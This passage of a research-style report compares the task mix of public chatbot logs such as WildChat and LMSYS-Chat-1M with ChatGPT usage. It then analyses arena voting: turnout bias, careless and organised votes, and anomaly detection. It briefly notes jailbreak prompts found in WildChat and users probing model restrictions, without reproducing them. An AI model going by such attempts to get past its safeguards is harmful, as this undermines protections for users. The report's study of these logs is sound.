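The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced conversation twice, once as a surplus in one category and once as a shortage in another. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, seven categories have a surplus: programming (9.0 points), fiction (5.7), questions about the model (4.3), arguments and summaries (3.9), greetings (3.8), games (3.4) and data analysis (1.5). The surpluses add up to 31.6 points and the shortages to 31.7, a difference due to rounding, so the distance is about 32 percent. For WildChat, it is 32.3 percent. In either dataset, nearly a third of the conversations would have to change category to match ChatGPT.

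The two free sites also differ from each other by 26 percent. WildChat has more translation and editing, which fits its many visitors who write in languages other than English. LMSYS-Chat-1M has more programming and questions about the model. Pooling the two datasets would cancel some of the skew in translation but none in fiction or health, where both datasets are skewed in the same direction.

The distance depends on how finely the categories divide the data. OpenAI's researchers also group the 23 kinds of request into seven broad topics, and with these the distance falls to about 22 percent for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 24 percent for WildChat. Writing takes up a similar share of ChatGPT conversations (28 percent) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (30 percent), but fiction makes up 5 percent of that writing in ChatGPT and 24 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Merging categories can hide differences but can't create them,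 so splitting the 23 categories further would either leave the distance at 32 percent or raise it.

### Problems with ChatGPT as the standard

The three columns come from different years. Visitors typed the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts between April and August 2023, whereas the ChatGPT messages date from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total in that time, so programming probably had a larger share in earlier years.

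If programming's share of ChatGPT messages fell in proportion to that of all work messages, which dropped from 47 to 30 percent, its final share of 4.2 percent implies a starting share of about 6.6 percent. That is still only half the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although ChatGPT's share may have been even higher in 2023. Timing also doesn't explain the WildChat-4.8M results well. That dataset runs to July 2025 and covers the whole period of the ChatGPT sample, but it is no closer to that sample than LMSYS-Chat-1M is.

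The ChatGPT sample is also limited, covering only logged-in adults on consumer plans who had not opted out of having their messages used for training. OpenAI published newer figures, up to September 2026, in *Signals individual data* (2026). It warns there that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. The Signals sample also leaves out deleted conversations and users whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned, according to OpenAI's *Data download*.

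The missing traffic matters most for programming. If all the missing requests were about programming, adding one for every ten requests in the ChatGPT sample would raise programming's share to about 13 percent, close to its share in LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore have about the right amount of programming, or even too little, for a target population that includes coding tools. But this adjustment would reduce the total distance only from 32 to 24 percent, because the surplus of fiction and model questions and the shortage of health questions would remain.

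The way OpenAI draws its sample has a small effect compared with the gap between ChatGPT and the free sites. For the working paper, its researchers drew conversations at random and took one message from each. For the Signals data, they draw messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, made up 4.3 percent of the first dataset and 7.5 percent in the Signals figures that a later study used. Writing stayed at 28.1 percent, and practical guidance moved by half a point. Some of these differences reflect the different months the two datasets cover.

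A more serious problem with the WildChat column is that 39 percent of the dataset consists of the templated prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found, many of which apparently came from software rather than people. This traffic may explain some of WildChat's odder figures, such as a share of data analysis 13 times ChatGPT's. The requests to create an image are also strange, since WildChat's chatbots replied in text. But scripts cannot explain the whole gap, because WildChat's users wrote about programming far more often than Bing Copilot's even before the surge of scripted traffic.

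### How the labels depend on the classifier

All these shares come from classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and different classifiers give very different pictures of the same site. The estimates of how much of WildChat is creative writing range from 6 to 62 percent:

| Estimate by | What counts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | "Assisting or creative writing" | 1,000, English | 61.9% |
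| Gupta and colleagues, keywords | Prompt contains "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene" | 573,453, English | 35% |
| Gupta and colleagues, language model | Any request for imaginative or speculative content | 573,453, English | 34% |
| Chang and colleagues | "Write fiction" | WildChat-4.8M | 6.0% |

Zhao and colleagues classified the first message of each conversation with a small model that imitates GPT-4's labels. Their category includes help with any kind of writing, so it may cover both a corrected business email and a vampire romance. Chang and colleagues split such requests among several categories. Their five writing categories together make up 35 percent of WildChat-4.8M, still far below Zhao and colleagues' 61.9 percent, but the two estimates also cover different languages and years.

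Gupta and colleagues checked their language model more thoroughly than the other researchers checked theirs. All three researchers labelled the same 300 conversations by hand. When the model labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97 percent of the time, and it found 94 percent of the fiction. Their definition of fiction is broad, though. The example in the model's instructions is a user who asks what would have happened if a character from *Game of Thrones* had been a lady, which another classifier might label as a question about a television series.

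The keyword search and the language model found almost the same number of fiction requests, but only about half of the conversations they identified were the same. The keywords missed stories that users requested in other words and wrongly included programmers' requests for a "script". Two classifiers may therefore produce the same percentage but select different conversations, and a researcher who used the keywords to remove fiction from a training set would leave much of it in.

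Differences in the data explain part of the gap between the 34 and 6 percent figures. Gupta and colleagues studied English conversations from the first edition, where a small group of heavy users wrote most of the fiction. The 195,271 fiction conversations they found would make up 4 percent of the 4.8 million in the later edition, not counting fiction in other languages or from later years. The later edition's standard release also excludes conversations flagged as toxic, and 35 percent of the fiction conversations in the first edition were flagged.

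Despite these disagreements, a developer could use the categories to correct the skew in tasks. Each conversation would get a weight equal to its category's share in ChatGPT divided by its share in the dataset. A health conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M would count about four times and a question about the model less than a tenth of a time. Uneven weights reduce precision, and the effective sample size becomes

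$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k p_k^2 / q_k}$$

With the shares in the table, this is about 55 percent of *n*, so the correction loses less than half of a very large dataset. The correction works only if the dataset contains every kind of request in the target population. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that WildChat has this range. They trained copies of the same language model on the opening prompts of different datasets, one copy per dataset, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT and OpenAssistant prompts better than any copy except those trained on those two datasets.

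But weighting changes only how much health questions count in total. If visitors to a free site ask different health questions from ChatGPT's users, counting each question four times doesn't correct that difference.

### Sexual and other flagged content

The measured share of WildChat that is offensive or explicit depends on the detector and on whether one counts messages or conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors on every turn. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 percent of users' turns, and Detoxify, an open-source program, flagged 8.12 percent. At least one of them flagged 10.46 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. When they read examples that only one tool had flagged, most of the flags were correct, so either tool on its own misses many offensive or explicit turns.

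Sexual content made up 88.5 percent of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged, or about 5.4 percent of all user turns. The figures are higher for whole conversations because one flagged turn by either side marks the conversation. Gupta and colleagues count 17 percent of English conversations as toxic by this standard.

Their own classifier labelled 57,724 English conversations, or 10 percent, as sexually explicit. In the hand-labelled sample, 84 percent of the conversations it labelled explicit were explicit, but it found only 69 percent of all the explicit ones. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate to about 12 percent, though the correction is imprecise because the sample had only 300 conversations. Nine in ten of the explicit conversations were requests for fiction. The toxicity label, which also covers violence and insults, appears on 35 percent of fiction conversations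 and 7 percent of the rest.

The same moderation tool allows a comparison with other datasets:

| Dataset | User turns flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,000 examples) | 3.08% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% |

With 1,000 examples, the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the gap between it and WildChat is probably real. The rate is almost forty times higher in WildChat than in ShareGPT, although people in both datasets were talking to OpenAI's models. ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to publish after finishing them, while WildChat's had to agree to publication before they typed anything. The two sites' visitors differ in other ways, but people's reluctance to post explicit chats on a public page probably explains much of the difference between these two rates.

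Neither rate measures how much sexual content mainstream assistants receive. OpenAI's usage reports give no figure, and its Signals sample would undercount such content because it excludes banned accounts and deleted conversations.

### Scripted requests and the Australian data

Scripted traffic can look like a change in human behaviour. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M from Australian internet addresses between April 2023 and July 2025. It used OpenAI's definitions of topics and of work, and compared the results with the Signals data.

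Ma and colleagues classed 61.1 percent of the Australian conversations in WildChat as work-related, against 37.3 percent for ChatGPT worldwide. In 74.8 percent, the user wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as a text or a translation, against 39.8 percent for ChatGPT. They also classified 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and all four had a higher share of work than ChatGPT: 83.8 percent for China, 53.0 for Canada, 51.0 for the United States and 40.9 for the United Kingdom. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from WildChat rather than from Australia. Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use the chatbot mainly to get tasks done, but they warn against reading the comparison as a national one, partly because of self-selection.

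Self-expression stayed below 10 percent of Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 34 percent in January 2025 and 60 percent in June. Ma and colleagues think users may have begun to use the system for personal matters because they had grown more familiar with it, or because better models encouraged them to.

Software is at least as likely an explanation. The surge of templated prompts had begun in September 2024, and the most common one, a role play for a game's group chat, would count as self-expression under OpenAI's definitions. In the Australian data, greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns per conversation, while conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96. A lonely person who wants to talk would usually send more than one message, but a program that starts a new conversation with each request would not. Ma and colleagues don't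 describe removing templated prompts, so their data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

The mix of languages is also suspicious. Persian accounts for 11.3 percent of the Australian conversations, twice as much as Chinese, although Persian speakers are a small minority in Australia. A few very active IP addresses, or people abroad who connected through Australian servers, could produce this result. Only 1,288 of the conversations, or 3.4 percent, mention anything specifically Australian, such as a local law, employer or university.

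People also paste the same text repeatedly by hand. The seven well-known jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues searched for appeared 9,845 times in the first edition of WildChat. Even if every appearance was in a separate conversation, that is just under 1 percent of the dataset, so this copying distorts the prompt distribution much less than the later templates do.

### Testing a chatbot and using one

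Someone comparing chatbots wants a prompt that shows which model is better and may not care about the answer, while someone fixing a draft or a broken program has to supply the details. If many visitors to the free sites were comparing models, their prompts should be shorter and odder than those of people with work to do.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, write that LMSYS-Chat-1M's users come to the site to evaluate models, and that the conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more edge cases and badly defined tasks. They also rated samples of prompts from both datasets using other researchers' scoring guide for prompt quality, and WildChat's prompts scored higher. Gupta and colleagues likewise suspect that the arena's game-like setting changes what people type.

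This evidence is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues treat all of LMSYS-Chat-1M as arena battles, although much of it comes from chats with a single model. Comparing battles with single-model chats on the same site would be a much better test, but the released records do not show which interface a visitor used.

Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat. This large difference may be due more to WildChat than to the arena. In ShareGPT, whose conversations come from ChatGPT and not from an arena, the average was 94, only somewhat higher than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Message lengths in WildChat also have a standard deviation of 1,609 tokens, so a minority of very long messages, such as pasted documents, raises its average.

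Questions about the model are the best evidence that visitors were testing it. Their share is 4.7 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1.1 percent in WildChat and 0.4 percent in ChatGPT. People using a chatbot for a task rarely need to ask what it is. The question is natural in an arena battle, where the site hides the models' names, and a visitor who has just picked an unfamiliar open model from a list may ask it too. WildChat's visitors already knew that they were using an OpenAI model. Other signs of testing are missing. Calculation has the same 3.0 percent share in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT, so visitors did not test the models with unusually many sums, although the classifier may have put riddles and logic puzzles in other categories.

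Follow-up messages may also help distinguish people who need a usable result from people testing a model, since the first group has good reason to ask for corrections, while testers can move on to the next question. Liu and colleagues read 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat and marked every user message after the first that gave feedback, for example by pointing out a mistake, rephrasing the request or praising the answer. The user's second message gave feedback in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations (58 percent) and 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations (88 percent). The selection of conversations should, if anything, have reduced this gap, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study of feedback and all contained some. But the samples are small, and the WildChat conversations had twice as many follow-up messages on average, so they may have come from unusually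 committed users.

Praise is also a poor sign that a task went well. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise had the lowest quality scores of all. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found many in which users were testing whether they could get past a model's restrictions.

People do much of their experimenting early on. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated what WildChat users asked for from the wording in which they asked. In "Please write a template email for school", the email is the request and "please" belongs to the wording. They followed 2,032 users who had been active for at least 15 days and had started at least 10 conversations, and counted how many distinct kinds of request and of wording each had used by the *i*-th conversation. Two simple formulas fit the averages almost perfectly:

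$$\text{kinds of request} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898$$

$$\text{kinds of wording} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

After 20 conversations, the average user had made about 14 kinds of request in only three or four kinds of wording. Most of the variety in wording had appeared within the first five conversations. Different people's prompts stayed as far apart as before, so users did not converge on one best way to ask. Users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Much of that difference may reflect how polite people already were, and Zhu and colleagues say they cannot establish causes from their data.

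A regular visitor adds many new tasks to the training data from these logs, but little new language. Even when a dataset seems to cover a wide range of topics, the variety of its wording depends heavily on how many different people contributed to it.

Zhu and colleagues also found that users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An arena adds new models all the time, so it may keep even regular visitors experimenting for longer than an ordinary assistant would. A researcher could use the anonymised user IDs in the 2023 arena votes to check whether returning visitors settled into fixed wording as quickly as WildChat users did.

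## Which visitors vote, and how carefully

Visitors can type a prompt, read two answers and leave without voting. Rankings and preference datasets include only the judgments of visitors who vote, so these people have selected themselves twice, first by coming to the site and then by voting.

### How often people vote

The published totals imply voting rates between 1 and 53 percent.

| Site and period | Votes | Compared with | Ratio |
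|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, June 2026 | over 82 million | over 700 million conversations | 12% |
| Arena, April 2026 | over 3.5 million | over 250 million conversations | 1.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, early 2024 | about 90,000 voters | over 1 million visitors | at most 9% |
| Search Arena, spring 2025 | 12,652 | 24,069 conversations | 53% |
| compar:IA, February 2026 | over 250,000 | over 600,000 prompts | 42% |
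| compar:IA, July 2026 release | about 208,000 | 641,277 turns | 32% |

The totals differ mostly because the operators counted different things. The June total from Angelopoulos, for example, includes single-model chats. The April figures come from a newsletter by the bank MUFG Americas, *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), which quotes Arena, and its 3.5 million votes may cover only one leaderboard. The 50 million votes that LMArena reported in January 2026 covered all its services, but a month later Arena described a new product as drawing on "5+ million" votes.

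The ratio for early 2024 mixes two counting methods, because Chiang and colleagues counted visitors with Google Analytics and voters by IP address. Their visitor count also includes people who only used the single-model chat.

Search Arena's 53 percent is the closest figure to a true turnout, because everyone there saw two answers, but it may still be too high. Miroyan and colleagues report 800 to 1,500 conversations a day over seven weeks, or roughly 40,000 to 75,000 in total, but they released only 24,069 after removing those with server errors and other faults. If people rarely voted in the removed conversations, turnout among everyone who started a conversation was lower.

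The compar:IA voting rates are calculated per prompt or per turn, and one conversation can contain several of either. If the average conversation had two prompts, the 600,000 prompts Termignon and colleagues counted would make 300,000 conversations, and the voting rate per conversation would be 83 percent. Their vote total may also include reactions to single messages. The July figures come from Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, who also found that people cast 89 percent of the decisive French votes after a single exchange.

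### How non-voters change a result

Low turnout does no harm if voters and non-voters have the same preferences. Suppose instead that 20 percent of an arena's visitors are enthusiasts, who prefer model A to model B 70 percent of the time and vote in 40 percent of their battles. The other visitors prefer A 40 percent of the time and vote in 5 percent of theirs. If everyone has the same number of battles, A's true support is

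$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 46\%$$

but its share of the votes is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.072}{0.12} = 60\%$$

The enthusiasts are a fifth of the visitors but cast two thirds of the votes. Weighting each vote equally, instead of each visitor, moves model A from 28 points behind model B to 70 points ahead, on the usual scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

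The size of the error follows a general rule. Let *v* be a visitor's chance of voting, with average *v̄*, and let *a* be that visitor's chance of preferring A. Then

$$\text{share among voters} - \text{share among visitors} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v,a)}{\bar v}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.0168 and the average voting rate is 0.12, so the error is 0.0168 / 0.12 = 0.14, or 14 points. Doubling both groups' voting rates would double both the covariance and the average, leaving the error at 14 points. A campaign for more votes therefore reduces this error only if it narrows the relative gap between the groups' voting rates.

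Votes alone are weak evidence of what all visitors prefer, because the non-voters' preferences are unknown. If 12 percent of visitors vote and 60 percent of those voters choose A, the share of all visitors who prefer A could be as low as 7 percent, if every non-voter prefers B, or as high as 95 percent, if every non-voter prefers A. At Search Arena's turnout, the same result would give a range of 32 to 79 percent. The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the non-voters' preferences.

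The chance of voting can also depend on the answers. A visitor who sees two nearly identical replies has little reason to click "tie", but has more reason to vote when the replies differ strikingly. Arena's ranking counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A is clearly better in 12 percent of conversations, B is clearly better in 8 percent, and the other 80 percent are ties. If every conversation gets a vote, A scores 52 percent and leads by 14 rating points. If people vote only when one answer is clearly better, A scores 60 percent and leads by 70. This error would remain even if the visitors matched the target population perfectly.

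Search Arena's public release contains conversations with and without votes, so researchers could compare their languages, topics, answer lengths and models to see which kinds of conversation tend to end in a vote.

### What the voting records show

No public study compares an arena's voters with its non-voters. Zhao, Rush and Goyal noted in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that nobody had described the motives or behaviour of an average user of such a site.

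The closest thing to direct evidence is a study that follows voters over time, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It uses a log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from April 2023 to August 2024. The log gives each voter an identifier hashed from their IP address, but it has no text and leaves out conversations without votes. Chen and colleagues kept 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed during the period, so any shift in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

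Voters became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it appeared during periods when the interface stayed the same as well as across interface changes.

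A change in who was voting does not seem to explain all of this. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the same identifier's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Later arrivals were also harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's expectations. In their account, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a personal threshold, so either a higher threshold or closer reading would produce the rise. However, because an identifier is an address, part of the change could come from new people using old addresses, such as each year's new students at a university.

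The same data contain some evidence that voters did not become more careless as the site grew in 2024. If they had, the stronger model in each pair would have won a share of the decisive votes that fell towards half, but that share showed no trend. Voters may still have been careless throughout.

### Reasons to vote

Showing the models' names after a vote encourages curious visitors to vote, but they can also see the names by voting at random.

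The leaderboard gives people who follow AI another reason to take part. Traffic on Search Arena rose around model updates and announcements, as votes on the main site had. It also dipped at weekends, which suggests that many people used it during work or study.

Operators also appeal to visitors' sense of purpose. Angelopoulos told Arena's users that their votes help keep the platform free and guide AI towards their values. The home page of compar:IA showed a running total of 226,277 votes against a goal of 300,000, with a message that visitors' votes would help improve models in less-resourced languages. These appeals probably work best on people who already care about the cause. Some voters also arrive with a particular comparison in mind. In 19 percent of the decisive French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the visitor had chosen which two models to compare.

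Yupp, a start-up that opened to the public in June 2025, paid users for feedback. According to Infinity Compliance, it offered free access to hundreds of models and gave users credits for saying which answers they preferred. YesPress describes payments through Base, a cryptocurrency network, and lists 1.3 million registered users, 90,000 of them active.

Yupp announced its closure in March 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*, its founders said they had not found a strong enough market, partly because models had improved so quickly. The closure is therefore little evidence about the quality of paid votes.

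Payment can reduce the error from non-voting even if it makes the average vote worse. In the example above, suppose that payment raises the other visitors' voting rate from 5 to 40 percent but makes half of their votes random. Those visitors then give A 45 percent of their votes instead of 40, and A's total comes to 50 percent, which is 4 points from the truth. The careful but unrepresentative votes were 14 points off. The benefit would shrink or vanish if payment also attracted people who came only for the money, or if a few of them voted hundreds of times.

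### Careless votes

If a fraction *r* of votes are coin flips, a model that would win a share *p* of careful votes gets

$$p' = (1-r)\,p + \frac{r}{2}$$

If 10 percent of votes are random, a 60 percent share falls to 59 percent and a 70-point lead falls to 63. Random votes narrow the gap between every pair of models but favour neither, so on average they don't change the order.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in a simulation that random votes caused large shifts in some models' rankings. They took about 55,000 released votes on 64 Chatbot Arena models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. With 10 percent random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

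Chance probably explains much of this. The two models moved in opposite directions, and when only 5 percent of votes were random, Llama-2-13b-chat dropped to 41st instead of rising. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, and closely ranked models with few votes change places easily. The same proportion of random votes would change the rankings much less in a dataset of many millions of votes.

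Nobody knows what proportion of votes are careless. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some of their users vote without reading both answers and go by length, tone or formatting. Voters on Search Arena agreed with experts more often than chance would produce, so their votes can't all be random, but a large minority could be. Voters who always click the same side would be easier to spot. In the French votes, the first model won 49.9 percent of the time, but this is only weak evidence that such voters are rare because the operators had balanced the release.

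Careless votes are hard to remove because honest people also disagree with each other. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were motivated, had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that removed votes that differed from the majority would have removed many of theirs.

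Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models, which people tend to agree on more than they do on single answers. This requires many votes per person, but the 2024 Chatbot Arena data averaged only 2.7 votes per address. They also propose asking voters to write a reason for their choice. This would discourage random clicks, but it would probably deter casual visitors more than enthusiasts and so widen the gap in voting rates between them.

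### How few votes decide the top places

One vote can affect a ranking far more than its share of the total suggests. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each vote moves a model's score by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a strong model has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak one, a win raises its score by 0.05 and a loss lowers it by 0.95, so one upset cancels nineteen expected wins.

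Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two neighbouring models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted all the scores to check the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. GPT-5.1 rated both choices as unlike what a typical user would prefer, so they may have been careless clicks or honest minority opinions.

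| Contest | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench compares only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would also make its ranking sturdier. Basketball rankings involve no voters, yet the top is almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's. Fragility comes mainly from close contests, and the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

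The test also looks for the worst possible removal, which random carelessness would rarely match. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, which gives some protection because it produces fewer of the lopsided battles in which an upset counts most. Readers can allow for near-ties by ignoring small gaps on the leaderboard, but systematic non-voting is more serious because it can create a large gap where none exists.

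### Organised voting and the defences against it

Organised voters all push in the same direction, so their votes do not cancel out. Zhao, Rush and Goyal ran a second simulation in which hostile voters cast 10 percent of the votes, always for a chosen model. All three test models rose by at least four places. Llama-2-7b-chat went from 21st to 17th, and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. Ten percent would be a very large number of votes on today's Arena, but Huang and colleagues cite other research in which much smaller efforts changed the top places.

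Arena's defences include automated checks for bots, a limit on votes from each internet address, the removal of duplicate prompts, and detection of malicious users, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025). The terms of service that Miroyan and colleagues reproduce forbid visitors to manipulate a ranking, use the site through a program, or pay others to use it for them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal object that these measures target bots more than careless humans, and found that the bot checks did not stop all automated use.

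Chiang and colleagues also designed a statistical test for anomalous voters, which compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote *H* is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, and each new vote gets the value

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier votes on the pair that are at least } H_i}{1 + \text{number of earlier votes on the pair}}$$

If 100 of 1,000 earlier voters chose the second model, another vote for it gets a value of 101/1,001, or about 0.10. The test then adds up −2 ln *pᵢ* over a user's votes, where *pᵢ* is the value for vote *i*. Five such votes total about 23, whereas someone who votes like everybody else would exceed 18.3 at most 5 percent of the time. The formula can flag only unusual votes for the second model, because a vote for the first always gets a value of 1, even if nearly everyone else preferred the second.

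Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users. At their stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users (52 percent) and one of the normal users (4 percent). They report a true positive rate of 90 percent, but that figure fits the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14), not the share of anomalous users who were flagged (13 of 25).

On a real site, far fewer than half of the users would be anomalous. If 1 percent of 10,000 users were, a test with these error rates would catch 52 of the 100 anomalous users and wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about one in nine flagged users would be anomalous. This estimate is rough because one wrongly flagged user among 25 normal users is consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from almost zero to 20 percent.

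The test also measures how unusual a person's votes are, and unusual votes aren't necessarily careless or dishonest. A visitor who consistently prefers short answers on a site where most people like long ones could look anomalous. Deleting that person's votes would make the remaining data agree better with the majority but represent the visitors less well. The average address also has fewer than three votes, so the test has too little data on most people.

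Arena's operators accept that organised voting is a weakness. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica, who worked on the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper, helped write a 2025 study of the problem. Huang and colleagues summarise its recommendations as user authentication, limits on how fast people can vote, and better detection of malicious votes. Authentication would make repeated voting harder and give researchers a better count of voters. It would also turn away some people who use the site because it requires no account, and occasional visitors would probably leave before enthusiasts.

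## What the votes reward

Anyone who chooses a chatbot by its arena ranking assumes that voters tend to pick the better answer. Researchers can test this on questions that have a right answer by fact-checking the chatbots' answers and comparing the results with the votes.

### Accuracy

Chiang and colleagues had experts judge 160 random battles from two pairings, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model wrote each answer or how the visitor had voted. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

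| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They think the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. They put the visitors' agreement with experts 5 to 10 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other, and attribute most of that gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the gap averages 14.5 points in the first pairing and only 1 point in the second.

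These agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most battles whoever judged them. Two people who favour the same model at rates *p* and *q* will agree by chance in a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of battles. For visitors and the first expert in the Llama pairing, chance agreement is about 75 percent, slightly above their actual agreement of 72.8 percent. Agreement exceeded chance by 5, 7 and 12 points in the other three comparisons between visitors and experts, and by 11 and 4 points between the two experts. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties. Still, the study is much better evidence that visitors and experts favour the same model than that a given vote goes to the more accurate answer.

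Visitors also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead over Llama-2-13B than the experts did. Its win rates translate to a lead of about 250 rating points among visitors and 350 among experts. If careless voting were the only reason for the gap, 18 to 27 percent of the visitors' votes in the two pairings would have to be random. The true share is probably lower, because visitors who read carefully but missed factual errors would also narrow the lead.

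Experts can be wrong about what a visitor wanted because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who typed a prompt knows the intention behind it. When three experts judged 100 battles from Search Arena, they agreed with the visitor in 68 percent of the battles without a tie, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Surge AI, which sells human labelling to AI developers, judged the votes much more harshly, disagreeing with 52 percent of the 500 it reviewed from the leaderboard. In one of its two examples, the visitor preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the losing answer was right. In the other, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

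The examples show that some votes reward false answers, but the 52 percent disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers already knew the vote, or what it did with ties. For example, if 150 of the votes were "tie" or "both are bad" and the reviewers always named a winner, all 150 would count as disagreements. That would leave 110 disagreements among the 350 votes for one answer, or 69 percent agreement, about the same as in Search Arena.

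Both sides had a stake in the result. Surge AI gains customers if developers stop trusting free votes, and Chiang and colleagues were checking their own site. Chiang and colleagues drew their battles at random, but from two lopsided pairings in which the better answer was often easy to spot. Surge AI's sample may instead lean towards disputed facts. Neither sample can show how often votes across the whole site go to the less accurate answer.

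Small errors of judgment matter more now that the leading models are close. On the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) gave the first model 1,527 points and the tenth 1,501. A 26-point lead means winning less than 54 percent of battles, so voters' slight preference for one style of presentation can determine the order.

### How style control works

In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the arena's operators, LMSYS, published a method for measuring such tastes. It records each answer's length in tokens and counts its headings, bold passages and lists, which chatbots format with a simple markup called Markdown. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

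The method puts these differences on a common scale and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

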